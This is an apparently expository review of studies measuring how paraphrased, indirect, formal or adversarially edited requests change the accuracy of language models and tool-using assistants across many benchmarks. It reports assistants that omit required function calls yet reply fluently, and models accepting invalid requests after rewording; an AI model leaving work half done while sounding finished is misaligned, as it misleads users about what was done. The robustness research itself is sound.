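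Crowdworkers reworded only the story's middle or the new fact. As they typed, the screen showed the overlap with the original to encourage them to move away from it. One of the researchers then checked every paraphrase, and 7,782 passed, about eight per problem. A paraphrase could differ somewhat in meaning as long as the logic of the problem and its gold answer stayed the same. For example, "The man saved 10% with a coupon" could replace "The man got a discount".

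The models ranged from simple word-counting classifiers to a small version of GPT-3, all far behind current systems. The most accurate was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that Srikanth and colleagues trained further on these tasks. After correcting for how they had sampled the problems, they found that its accuracy on the paraphrases was 78% to 88%, depending on the source of the problems, and its P_C was 0.86 to 0.92. On one of the four sources, accuracy was 84.6% and P_C was 0.901. The variance due to wording is then (1 − 0.901)/2, or about 0.05, which is about 38% of the total variance of 0.13 in whether the model was right.

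GPT-3 had a similar P_C on that source, 0.88, but its accuracy was only 51%, barely better than guessing between two options. A classifier that gives mostly the same answer to everything is also consistent. Srikanth and colleagues saw this when they trained RoBERTa on 5% or less of the task examples. Its consistency fell as it trained further and learned to distinguish the problems. More general pretraining, however, raised both accuracy and consistency, and consistency rose fastest during the first 100 million words or word pieces.

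Two language models also paraphrased the same sentences, producing 7,295 valid paraphrases. On three of the four sources, RoBERTa was more consistent on these than on the human paraphrases. A likely reason is that the human paraphrases changed more of the vocabulary and syntax. But they were also less similar to the originals in meaning, and their writers had seen the whole problem, while the paraphrasing models saw only the sentence. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

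### Thirteen models on four benchmarks

Faghih and colleagues applied most of these measures to newer models. They randomly sampled factual questions from SimpleQA (1,129) and TruthfulQA (511), and math problems from GSM8K (989) and MATH-500 (152). GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. Fairly light rewordings could still pass the 0.8 overlap filter described earlier.

Average accuracy usually changed by 0 to 5 points, and a few scores rose. The largest change was a 7.3-point drop for the small model Qwen 3 1.7B on MATH-500. These averages include the original wording, so they slightly understate the drop. On GSM8K, with about 8.4 paraphrases per question, a reported drop of 5.4 points corresponds to about 6 points on the paraphrases alone.

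Results on individual questions changed much more than average accuracy did. Majority mismatch reached 23.1% for Qwen 3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, although its accuracy by majority vote was exactly the same as on the originals. The published percentages imply that, of 385 questions, the model lost 22 correct answers and gained 22 others, which accounts for 11.4 percentage points of the mismatch. The rest comes from changes between wrong answers and questions the model did not attempt, which the grading labels separately. A change from a wrong answer to "I don't know" therefore counts as a mismatch, even though it can be an improvement for users.

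The mathematics benchmarks don't have this complication. On MATH-500, Qwen 3 0.6B had a majority mismatch of 23.3%, or 30 of 129 questions, with 18 losses and 12 recoveries. That is a net drop of 4.7 points, which could easily be chance: if losses and recoveries were equally likely, at least 18 of the 30 would be losses 18% of the time.

Strict and any-wording accuracy show how wide the range behind a single score can be. These are results on TruthfulQA, in percent.

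| Model | Original | Average | Strict | Any | Majority mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 85.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 65.2 | 61.3 | 44.1 | 75.5 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 55.8 | 40.2 | 72.2 | 16.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 35.7 | 38.6 | 16.9 | 63.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 16.9 | 18.3 | 7.0 | 37.4 | 23.1 |

Qwen 3 4B did slightly better on average after rewording, yet it answered only 17% of the questions correctly in every wording and 63% in at least one. Faghih and colleagues interpret a correct answer in at least one wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge but doesn't reliably retrieve it, and they try to recover that knowledge by having the model paraphrase the question before answering. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when the model has to write out its answer. This is convincing when the answer is the name of a city, but less so for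 a math problem whose answer is a small whole number, especially when the model gets about nine attempts.

The paper reports conflicting sets of up to 47%, with the highest share for Qwen 3 0.6B on GSM8K. This seems too low, because the model answered 87.1% of questions correctly in at least one wording but only 22.2% in every wording (its strict accuracy), which puts the share of conflicting sets at about 65%. The paper also gives much higher strict accuracies for GSM8K, but only the lower figures fit its detailed breakdown of conflicts. On the lower figures, GPT-4.1 got 94.0% of the original questions right and 70.0% right in every wording. Its majority mismatch was just 3.1%, because a majority vote hides a failure on one or two wordings out of nine.

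Faulty paraphrases may explain some of those failures. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 92% of the GSM8K pairs and 95% to 98% of the pairs from the other benchmarks. Strict accuracy is very sensitive to such errors. If only 3% of paraphrases were faulty, scattered at random, about 23% of the GSM8K sets would contain at least one.

When the researchers also required GPT-5 to approve each GSM8K paraphrase, majority mismatch fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. The extra check therefore removed a third to a half of the already small mismatch in the two stronger models, and what remains is about as large as the share of answers that flipped when Kübler and colleagues reran a model. Rejected paraphrases and rerun variation could account for a much smaller share of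 Llama 3 8B's mismatch.

Larger models were generally more stable. On GSM8K, majority mismatch fell from 17.7% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 4.1% for the largest, and letting the models reason at length before answering lowered these figures to 12.5% and 3.1%. Reasoning also reduced mismatch on average across the four benchmarks, but on SimpleQA it increased mismatch for four of the six Qwen 3 models, including the largest, whose mismatch rose from 15.0% to 20.5%.

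## How much do dialogue systems and assistants lose when users reword a request?

The measured losses range from almost nothing to about half of a system's successes. Casual rewording seems to reduce recent assistants' performance only slightly in most tests. Indirect and formal requests have reduced it much more, often because the assistant left out part of the work. Older dialogue systems lost only a few points even when most of the words changed, but they had narrower tasks and received credit for partly correct answers.

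### Dialogue systems before large language models

Dialogue systems of the late 2010s and early 2020s typically had a separate component that turned each utterance into a dialogue act. Large language models now mostly do this job, so results for those components are mainly of historical interest. They still have one advantage over results from newer tests, because a dialogue act specifies exactly what the system should have understood.

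The paraphrases that Liu and colleagues generated from dialogue acts are one part of LAUG, their toolkit for testing this component. LAUG alters utterances in three other ways:

- Word-level edits replace, insert, swap or delete words, and sometimes substitute a new slot value.
- Simulated speech recognition reads the text aloud by computer and transcribes it again, which can turn "for 3 people" into "free people".
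- Simulated disfluency adds pauses, repetitions and corrections, such as "I want to go to Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge."

The researchers scored each model by F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's predictions that are correct) and recall R (the share of the correct items that it finds):

F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

The table shows F1 on MultiWOZ for five models trained on the original conversations. BERT and GPT-2 are early pretrained language models, and ToD-BERT is BERT with extra training on task-oriented dialogue. MILU and CopyNet are not pretrained.

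| Model | Original | Word edits | Paraphrases | Speech recognition | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.40 | 90.96 | 88.51 | 82.35 | 85.98 |
| ToD-BERT | 93.28 | 91.27 | 88.95 | 81.16 | 87.18 |
| GPT-2 | 91.53 | 85.35 | 88.23 | 80.74 | 84.33 |
| MILU | 91.33 | 88.26 | 87.20 | 77.98 | 83.67 |
| CopyNet | 90.97 | 85.25 | 87.40 | 71.06 | 77.66 |

Paraphrasing lowered these models' scores by 3.3 to 4.9 points. On Frames, a smaller collection of conversations, it lowered them by 4.3 to 6.4 points. These are modest losses for paraphrases that changed 74.4% of the words. Simulated speech recognition changed only 14.5% of the words but lowered BERT's score by 11.1 points, more than twice as much as paraphrasing.

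The likely reason is that the speech errors altered 40.8% of the slot values (the details a model must identify, such as a destination), while the paraphrases altered 13.3%. LAUG restores the original value when a paraphrase garbles it, but it leaves misheard values in the simulated speech. If "Cambridge" is still in the sentence, a model can often identify the destination however the rest is worded.

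Some of the loss on paraphrases may also come from faulty test items. Human annotators checked 1,000 items and accepted the dialogue acts of 97.7%. If the other 2.3% had the wrong gold answer, they could account for a point or two of BERT's 4.9-point drop.

Liu and colleagues then retrained the models with as many altered utterances as original ones, divided equally among the four types. BERT recovered nearly all of its loss on disfluent speech, rising from 85.98 to 92.71, and most of its loss on simulated speech recognition. On paraphrases it rose only from 88.51 to 89.45. GPT-2 and CopyNet gained more on paraphrases, but all five models ended up between 88.0 and 89.9. Faulty items could have limited them all to similar scores. Handling rewording may also be harder to learn from examples than ignoring "um", because rewording has no fixed pattern.

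Scores were much lower in the test with real users, which used 240 recorded spoken requests transcribed by speech recognition software. BERT's F1 was 65.22, 28 points below its original MultiWOZ score, and 69.12 after the extra training. The 28-point gap includes the effect of speech recognition errors as well as paraphrase. When Liu and colleagues sorted BERT's 48 errors by hand, 21 involved unfamiliar wording, 14 the characteristics of speech and 12 noise, with some errors in more than one group. The extra training barely helped with users' wording, which was still involved in 20 of the remaining 44 errors.

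Much smaller edits can cause larger losses if a tester picks the most damaging ones. In *NATURE*, Alfonso-Hermelo, Rashid and colleagues (2021) made one change to each utterance in three collections of commands to voice assistants and flight-booking systems. They either added a filler such as "like" or "if you can", or replaced one word with a supposed synonym or a similar-sounding word. They chose the edit at random in one version of the test, and in a harder version they chose the edit to each utterance that left a BERT-based model least confident of the right answer. They report that accuracy fell by up to 40%.

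That figure overstates the effect of rewording, because many of the edits are not paraphrases. For example, in the command "add tune to sxsw fresh playlist", the synonym program replaced "add" with "play", which changes the intent, and "fresh" with "cool", which changes the playlist's name. Synonym edits made up about three-quarters of the items in the harder version of the flight-booking test. In the harder version of SNIPS, one of the voice-assistant collections, just over half of the edits added a closing phrase such as "if you can". Most of these phrases leave the request intact, although "right now" could be read as a time.

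### Email assistants and ten styles of request

The most detailed recent evidence on assistants that use tools comes from *Lost in the Request*, published in October 2026. Its researchers used three benchmarks:

- **EnronQA** has 400 questions about the contents of a person's inbox. A search program finds five emails that look relevant, and the model answers from them.
- **ToolTalk** has 50 conversations with 194 user turns, in which the assistant can call 28 functions. A conversation succeeds only if the assistant makes every required call and takes no incorrect action.
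- **WorkBench** has 90 email tasks in a simulated office. A task succeeds only if the mailbox and other records end up exactly as they should.

The language model gpt-5.4-mini rewrote each request in ten styles. Four plain styles (direct, concise, calm and grammatical) served as a control. The other six were indirect, formal, casual, verbose, emotional and non-native. For each of these six, the model wrote six candidates with different framings, and the researchers' program favored the openings it had used least so that the indirect versions, for example, wouldn't all start with "I was wondering".

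A rewrite then had to pass several checks. A program confirmed that every number was still there. A stronger model, gpt-5.4, judged whether the rewrite was a request for exactly the same information and had the intended style. For most of the six marked styles, it also judged whether a person could plausibly have typed the rewrite. Two of the researchers labeled 120 rewrites themselves and agreed on every one about whether the original intent was preserved.

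The table shows how each style changed the score of gpt-5.6-terra, a recent OpenAI model that is no longer among the strongest. Asterisks mark changes that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Style | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Score on original requests (%)* | *92.8* | *52.7* | *90.7* |
| Direct | +0.3 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| Calm | −0.5 | +1.3 | −1.9 |
| Grammatical | 0.0 | −4.8 | −2.6 |
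| Concise | 0.0 | −9.0* | +4.1 |
| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Verbose | −3.0* | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Emotional | +0.5 | −8.7 | −8.5* |
| Non-native | −1.8 | −9.3* | −4.1 |

Indirect requests were the only style that significantly lowered the score on all three benchmarks. On ToolTalk, the assistant's success rate on conversations that had an indirect version fell from 52.4% to 29.9%, a relative drop of 43%. Formal requests lowered scores on both benchmarks that involve actions but had little effect on questions about emails. Casual requests, with their slang and missing capitals, did not significantly lower the score on any benchmark.

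Most of the plain rewrites lowered performance only slightly, which suggests that rewriting a request isn't harmful in itself. The exception is the concise style on ToolTalk, which lowered performance by 9.0 points. The researchers attribute this to the instructions already being terse, so that shortening them further was not a neutral change. On average, the four plain styles lowered performance on ToolTalk by 3.6 points. If any rewrite causes a drop of that size there, indirectness adds about 19 points to the drop.

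ToolTalk's scoring also makes the drop look larger than it would for single requests. Its conversations average about four user turns, and a conversation fails if even one call is missing. If all turns were equally hard and independent, a fall from 52.4% to 29.9% per conversation would correspond to a fall from about 85% to 73% per turn. Turns are at least partly independent because the software restores the correct history before each one.

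With only 50 conversations, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the loss from the indirect style on ToolTalk runs from 10.9 to 35.4 points. The researchers also made 42 comparisons on this model, including four varieties of English not shown in the table, and about two of them would look significant by chance even if wording had no effect. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.001. The indirect and formal results on ToolTalk meet this threshold, but those on WorkBench, at 0.002 and 0.003, narrowly miss it. Still, the same two styles stand out on both benchmarks, which would be odd if the results were due to chance.

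On ToolTalk, indirect requests also lowered the success rate of gpt-5.4-mini by 19.7 points from a baseline of 37.3%, and that of Kimi-K2.6 by 14.3 points from 39.3%. These models lost 53% and 36% of their original successes, compared with 43% for gpt-5.6-terra. gpt-5.6-terra had the best original score but was therefore not clearly the most robust. Formal requests had a less consistent effect, lowering the success rate of gpt-5.4-mini by 16.7 points but that of Kimi-K2.6 by only 3.5, which was not significant.

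A program produced the Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and Black South African English versions by applying grammatical features that linguists have documented for each variety. On ToolTalk, gpt-5.6-terra scored 14.7 points lower with the Indian English versions and no lower with the Black South African ones. The researchers describe the results as a deliberate worst case because the program used these features as densely as possible. The results don't measure how well the assistants serve actual speakers.

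### Where the assistants went wrong

On ToolTalk, the assistant mostly failed by omitting required calls. The share it made fell by 11.3 points for indirect requests and 10.3 for formal ones. The rate of incorrect actions didn't change significantly in either case. A user might not notice the missing calls, since the assistant can reply fluently after completing only part of the task.

With formal requests on WorkBench, the share of tasks in which the assistant made no function calls rose from 0.4% to 12.2%. This increase is nearly the same size as the drop in accuracy. Unwanted changes to the records fell from 8.9% of tasks to 4.8%, as one would expect from an assistant that acts less.

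It's less clear why the assistant failed on indirect requests in WorkBench. It made no tool call in only 1.5% of tasks. The researchers point out that its calls matched the correct ones less well, with F1 down by 8.4 points. But casual requests lowered the same F1 by 14.8 points while accuracy hardly changed, so a poorer match doesn't by itself explain the failures.

The researchers suggest that the styles lower performance when they make the request less explicit. They checked how often the main verb of the original request, such as "delete", was still the main verb of the rewrite. It was in only 5% of indirect versions on ToolTalk and WorkBench, and the rate was also low for formal versions, which usually kept the verb but often moved it into a subordinate clause, as in "I would like to ask whether you could delete…". Moving the verb can't be the whole explanation, though, because verbose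 versions on WorkBench kept the main verb slightly less often than formal ones (14.4% against 15.5%) but lost only 1.9 points.

For questions about emails, some of the loss came from the search program rather than the language model. With a traditional keyword search, which ranks emails by the words they share with the request, verbose questions lowered gpt-5.6-terra's accuracy by 26.0 points. The extra words produced irrelevant matches, and the right email appeared among the top five 28.0 points less often. Longer padding did more harm. Among questions whose email the search had found with the original wording, it still found the email for 95.7% of the least padded quarter but only 44.6% of the most padded. The EnronQA figures in the table come from a search model that has learned which terms matter, and it avoided almost all of this loss. With that model, indirect questions lowered accuracy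 by 3.2 points but search success by only 1.8, so at least some of those errors arose after the search.

The EnronQA losses are probably slightly overstated. Across all ten styles, 44 questions were marked right in the original wording but wrong after rewriting, even though the search had found the email. In 9 of the 44, the cause was a faulty gold answer or an overly strict grader.

### Is a hint still a request?

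One objection to these results is that a hint isn't always a request. Someone who says "It's nearly seven and we still don't have a table" may want the assistant to book one, or may just be complaining. An assistant that can delete emails or spend money arguably shouldn't act on a remark like that without checking. If so, part of the 22.4-point drop reflects reasonable caution that the benchmark counts as failure.

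This objection applies to only some of the indirect requests. Some use conventional phrasings such as "I was wondering what…" and "Do you happen to know…", which English speakers routinely understand as requests. Others say that the user lacks some piece of information, or that somebody else has asked for it, and these are closer to hints. The published results combine all of them. Separate scores for conventional requests and hints would largely settle the question.

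The check on meaning doesn't settle it either, because the judging model had to decide whether two versions were requests for the same information. That works well for EnronQA, where answering a user who only hints at a question does no harm. For an action, the user must also have told the assistant to go ahead, and two messages can concern the same email without both giving that instruction.

The formal style may have a similar problem. The researchers wrote their published instructions for it for use with questions about email, and suggested openings such as "Could you please confirm…" and "I wanted to check…". If the model used such openings for WorkBench tasks, some formal rewrites may have sounded like requests for information, which could help explain why the assistant so often did nothing.

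Caution is a poor explanation for the indirect results on WorkBench, though, because the assistant held back on only 1.5% of those tasks. The quality of the rewrites is a bigger concern. Of the 90 indirect versions, 26 failed the checks, mostly because hiding the operation also hid which record the user meant. Yet the published results for this style list all 90 tasks. The 10.7-point loss amounts to about ten tasks, so the rejected versions alone could account for it if the results include them.

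The strongest evidence that explicitness matters comes from ToolTalk, where performance fell sharply for three models. It remains uncertain how much performance falls for ordinary polite requests, as opposed to hints.

### Casual rewording on two other benchmarks

A broader study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), found that how much rephrasing lowers performance depends heavily on the task. It tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. In τ-bench, an assistant serves simulated airline customers according to company rules. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. For each task, GPT-4o wrote five rephrasings that imitate how people type, with abbreviations, sentence fragments and some typos.

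Their measure of robustness is a ratio:

prompt robustness = min(accuracy on rephrased tasks / accuracy on original tasks, 1)

This score is one minus the relative drop, capped at 1, so a model that improves after rephrasing scores the same as one whose performance doesn't change.

Most of the leading models lost very little on τ-bench, but the same kind of rephrasing caused pronounced drops for several models on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to how much freedom the assistant has. The airline assistant in τ-bench has a small set of valid actions, so a slight misreading of the request often leads to the same booking. On GAIA, a slight misreading can start a different web search, and the error grows over the following steps. Another possible reason is that the airline assistant can ask the simulated customer what they meant.

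Limited freedom can't be the only thing that protects an assistant from rewording, because indirect requests still greatly reduced performance on ToolTalk, which also restricts the assistant to a fixed set of functions. The type of rewording probably matters too, since the rephrasings in this study are mostly casual, and casual requests also had little effect on the email assistants' performance.

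Both results need some caution. Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 τ-bench tasks that an earlier review had found free of errors, so each task accounts for almost four percentage points. The rephrasings include typos, so the losses aren't purely due to paraphrase. Some rephrasings also make the task easier. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a rephrased version names both France and Paris, which removes two of the steps.

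The same study also made a fifth of the assistant's function calls run into problems such as timeouts and error messages, and most models coped well. The models differed much more in how well they handled rephrased requests, and the newest ones did modestly better.

### Vague and contradictory requests

Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, tested seven models on single function calls with changes at different points in the process. Average success fell from 97.9% on unaltered tasks to 77.3% when the user's request was altered. This drop can't be attributed to paraphrase alone, because rewording and indirectness are only one of four types of change to the request. The others leave details vague, add distracting material or introduce a contradiction, and distraction did the most harm.

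The benchmark labels each change light, medium or heavy by how much it obscures the request, not by how many words it replaces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on every unaltered task, and on 97.4%, 87.0% and 51.0% of the light, medium and heavy versions. DeepSeek V4 Pro also succeeded on every unaltered task, and on 99.0%, 88.5% and 55.2% of the altered versions. Across all four types of change, the light versions lowered these models' success rates by no more than about three points. The large losses appear only where the user has become hard to understand, and there a sensible assistant might ask a question instead of making a call.

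Choosing the wrong function was the underlying error in 89.9% of the assistant's failures on altered requests. In one original request, the user asks for a metro route from a hotel to an expo and specifies "the way to go, not just the time". The assistant can choose between a function that calculates routes and one that estimates travel times, so a rewording that blurs this phrase could easily lead it to the wrong one. gpt-5.4-mini succeeded on 21 of 30 altered requests whether or not it was told to reason step by step about the function's arguments.

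### Requests that the system should refuse

Rewording can also make a system do something it should have refused. Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury (2026), in *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?*, studied small open models that translate a network operator's request into enforceable requirements. For example, "a node with at least 4 CPU cores" becomes a minimum value for a setting. Of their 716 requests, 521 were valid. The other 195 were ambiguous, contradictory, garbled or impossible to support, and the correct response to each was an empty list.

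Claude Sonnet 5.5 helped to rewrite every request in three ways. The first stayed close to the original wording but added chat about the operator's work around the request. The second reworded the request, changed the order of the requirements and added a sentence of background. The third turned it into a hurried list with typos. Rewrites of invalid requests kept the original defects. A human reviewer checked the rewrites of 100 requests and agreed with 95% of them.

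In a test of four models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, each with four kinds of prompt, rewording valid requests lowered F1 in 14 of the 16 combinations, by up to 9.4 points. For this F1 score, a requirement counts as correct only if every part of it is right. When the prompt included worked examples, three of the four models lost at most 2.5 points.

Rewording affected invalid requests more. The share that the models correctly rejected fell in 15 of the 16 combinations, by up to 18.8 points. Worked examples helped less here, and the same three models still lost 4.4 to 11.4 points. Reordering the request or turning it into a list tended to hide contradictions, so the models accepted more requests with incompatible requirements. The friendly opening and closing sentences made garbled fragments look like normal requests, and the models more often produced settings that no operator had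 asked for.

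## How much do models lose on reworded question-answering and reasoning tests?

Rewording the questions in a standard test usually lowers a model's average accuracy by a few percentage points, and by as much as 10 for some small models. Many more individual answers change than the drop in average accuracy suggests. Some studies report far larger losses, but these mostly come from rewordings designed to mislead the model, from scoring that counts a question as wrong if the model misses any one of many wordings, or from replies in a format the grading program can't read.

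### Early results

In *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, Gan and Ng (2019) reworded questions from SQuAD, a test in which a system answers by picking a few words from a Wikipedia paragraph. The F1 score gives partial credit when the chosen words overlap with the correct ones.

The researchers made two sets of paraphrases. For the ordinary set, a neural network rewrote each question using a suggested word or phrase, for example changing "incompatible" to "inconsistent". Two annotators had to agree that the meaning was the same. On the 1,062 questions that passed, BERT's F1 fell from 90.8 to 87.6, and two older systems lost 2.0 and 3.3 points.

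For the other set, Gan and Ng rewrote 56 questions by hand, using words that appear in the passage near a wrong answer. In one passage, Doctor Who episodes "have been televised since 1963" and filming for HDTV began in 2009. When the question about the start of HDTV broadcasts became "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", the predicted answer changed from 2009 to 1963. BERT lost 26.1 points on this set, and the weakest system lost 43.3. A fairly light rewording can therefore lower scores a lot when someone chooses the words to mislead, which ordinary users don't do.

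Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, tested whether models could still tell if one sentence follows from another after a program had reworded one or both. RoBERTa changed its prediction on 8.0% of the 1,126 reworded pairs, but its accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 82.6%. With only two possible answers, each change either made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. The published percentages imply 52 changes of the first kind and 38 of the second, a difference that could easily be chance (McNemar's statistic is 2.2, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level). GPT-3 was nearly as accurate on the original pairs but changed 10.1% of its predictions.

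RoBERTa changed 5.5% of its right answers and 20.9% of its wrong ones after rewording, which would be expected if it had low confidence in many of the wrong answers. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 changed their predictions 3.6 to 5.0 percentage points more often when both sentences were reworded than when only one was.

### Thirty-four models on six benchmarks

Lunardi and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the models had to answer with only an option number. The table shows the models' average accuracy on the original questions and the share of questions on which a model gave at least three different answers across the six wordings.

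| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Original accuracy | Three or four different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Science reasoning | 2,566 | 63% | 2.8% |
| HellaSwag | Commonsense continuations | 15,011 | 53% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 57 academic subjects | 18,957 | 53% | 3.7% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 1,487 | 59% | 4.4% |
| RACE | Reading comprehension | 11,949 | 53% | 5.5% |
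| SciQ | Science facts | 2,996 | 71% | 1.7% |

Models gave at least two different answers to 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Their answers were least consistent on RACE and OpenBookQA, which often require several steps of inference.

Lunardi and colleagues made 1,000 versions of each test by randomly picking one of the six wordings for every question. On MMLU, accuracy on the original test was above the middle half of the accuracies on these versions for 28 of the 34 models, within it for five and below it for one. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

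These counts show the direction of the change but not its size. The test has nearly 14,000 questions, so scores on random versions of it differ very little. Even if every answer were as unpredictable as a coin toss, the middle half of those scores would span only about 0.6 points, so a model that lost half a point would count among the 28.

Lunardi and colleagues plot the decline for each benchmark but don't give the numbers. They report an average accuracy across all models of 0.54 on both the first and the last paraphrase. Average accuracy on the original questions is about 0.59 if each of the six benchmarks is weighted equally and about 0.55 if each question is weighted equally. The average drop is therefore roughly one to five percentage points, although the averages for the original questions also include some training questions.

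The ranking of the models barely changed. Lunardi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which, when there are no ties, is

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau between the models' rankings on the original and reworded questions was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least 95% of pairs of models kept their order. This is to be expected when average scores range from 24% to 87%, because a loss of a few points rarely moves one model past another. The top five models were only a point or so apart, so their order is much easier to change.

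Among models with more than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the more accurate ones were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, likely because some of them weren't doing the task. Six models scored between 22% and 27% on every benchmark, which is what a model would get by always choosing the same option number, and that would make it perfectly consistent. At least one of the six, gemma-7b-it, probably didn't score low for lack of knowledge, since it averaged 24% while an updated version of the same size averaged 59%.

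Results can also vary with the wording of the whole prompt. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) reports that paraphrasing prompts changed accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by up to 10%. These changes can be gains as well as losses.

### Two small models on science questions

In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) tested two 7-billion-parameter models on samples of 300 questions from ARC-Easy and 299 from ARC-Challenge. When the questions were paraphrased, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 90% to 84% on ARC-Easy and from 89% to 83% on ARC-Challenge. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 84% to 74% on ARC-Easy and from 75% to 69% on ARC-Challenge.

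The drops are probably not due to chance, though the samples are small. On 299 questions, a six-point drop means that 18 more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. That difference is statistically significant by McNemar's test unless more than 84 answers switched in either direction.

Wording alone may not have caused the drops. Each model answered paraphrases written by the other, one per question. Automatic checks required each paraphrase to differ from the original and be of reasonable length, but did not test whether it kept the meaning, and Navarro Carranza found some that added or left out information. The models also had to reply in a rigid format, which seems to have caused some of the errors. However, questions whose paraphrases kept failing the checks stayed in their original wording, which would make the drop look smaller.

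### Twenty wordings of each problem

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, tested eight open models on 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard, with about 20 rewordings per problem. They report each model's score on the original wording, in the worst case (strict accuracy) and in the best case (any-wording accuracy). The table shows four of the models on GSM8K, with the last column calculated from the others.

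| Model | Original | Worst case | Best case | Share of right answers lost in at least one rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 99.0% | 60% |
| Phi-4 | 93.4% | 38.2% | 99.2% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6% | 18.8% | 97.4% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.4% | 2.8% | 91.2% | 94% |

Even a low failure rate per rewording can produce a large worst-case drop over 20 rewordings. If each one independently broke 4.4% of Phi-4's right answers, about 41% of those answers (0.956²⁰) would survive all 20, taking accuracy from 93.4% to a worst-case 38%. A 4.4% failure rate is in line with the drops of three to six points in average accuracy that Faghih and colleagues found on the same benchmark.

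Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording, because those models lose far more from rewording than they gain. This imbalance is largely arithmetic, since a model that starts at 94.8% can gain at most 5.2 points but can lose up to 94.8. The stronger models in the table lost a smaller share of the answers they originally had right than the weaker ones did. On MMLU the shares were closer together, at 71% to 88% for all eight models.

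Some of the rewordings also go well beyond paraphrase, such as turning the problem into a program, removing content or adding ambiguity. A language model checked that each version still had the same answer, with no human review. In the paper's main example, Phi-4 solves a problem about the thickness of four books, but its answer to a reworded version is that there is too little information. The paper prints only part of that version, a string of questions without any of the measurements, and Phi-4's answer is correct if the full version omits them too.

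The results also depended on which models wrote, checked and graded the rewordings. With other combinations, the average share of problems that a model solved in the original wording but failed in at least one rewording fell from 45.9% to between 34.0% and 36.2%.

Qwen3-8B scored only 48.0% on the original GSM8K problems, whereas Faghih and colleagues measured 93.2% for the same model on their sample. A gap that large probably comes from how the test ran the model or extracted its answers, not from the model's arithmetic.

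### Clinical questions

In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to reword 200 multiple-choice medical questions in ten ways, such as expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Checks by entailment classifiers, two language models and a clinician left 1,761 of the 2,000 rewordings.

Researchers tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model and the source of the questions, 7% to 17% of the rewordings changed the answer. On 15% to 37% of the questions, the model was right in some wordings and wrong in others. These figures measure how often rewording changes the result, not how much accuracy falls. The model with the 15% figure had an accuracy of only 29%, and guessing among five options would give 20%.

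Reframing the question and switching from clinical to lay language caused the most changes, while abbreviations and passive voice caused fewer. Medical training didn't reliably make models more stable. A model's confidence was also a weak warning sign. For example, Qwen2.5-3B had an average confidence of 0.90 on the MedQA questions but answered 40% of them correctly.

Most of these tests, like the ARC tests above, used models compressed to four bits per parameter. Alkaeed and colleagues reran eight of the larger models at full precision. The share of unstable questions was higher with compression in 13 of 16 comparisons, and the average increase across all 16 was 2.8 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions, the share was 20% with compression and 12% without. Part of the instability in small-model studies may therefore come from compression.

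### Opinion questions

Opinion questions have no correct answer, so rewording can't lower accuracy, but it can change what a model says. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, asked five models 200 such questions in six wordings each and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither". For the three most consistent models (DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), about 90% to 91% of answers matched the most common answer to the same question. With five paraphrases and three possible answers, at least two answers must agree, so this measure can't fall below 40%.

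A model that says yes to almost everything also looks consistent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement between answers to the original and reworded questions, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a model says yes 90% of the time and no otherwise, whatever the wording. Chance agreement is then 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so an observed agreement of 88% gives a kappa of only 0.33. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had kappas of about 0.31, compared with 0.64 to 0.67 for the other three.

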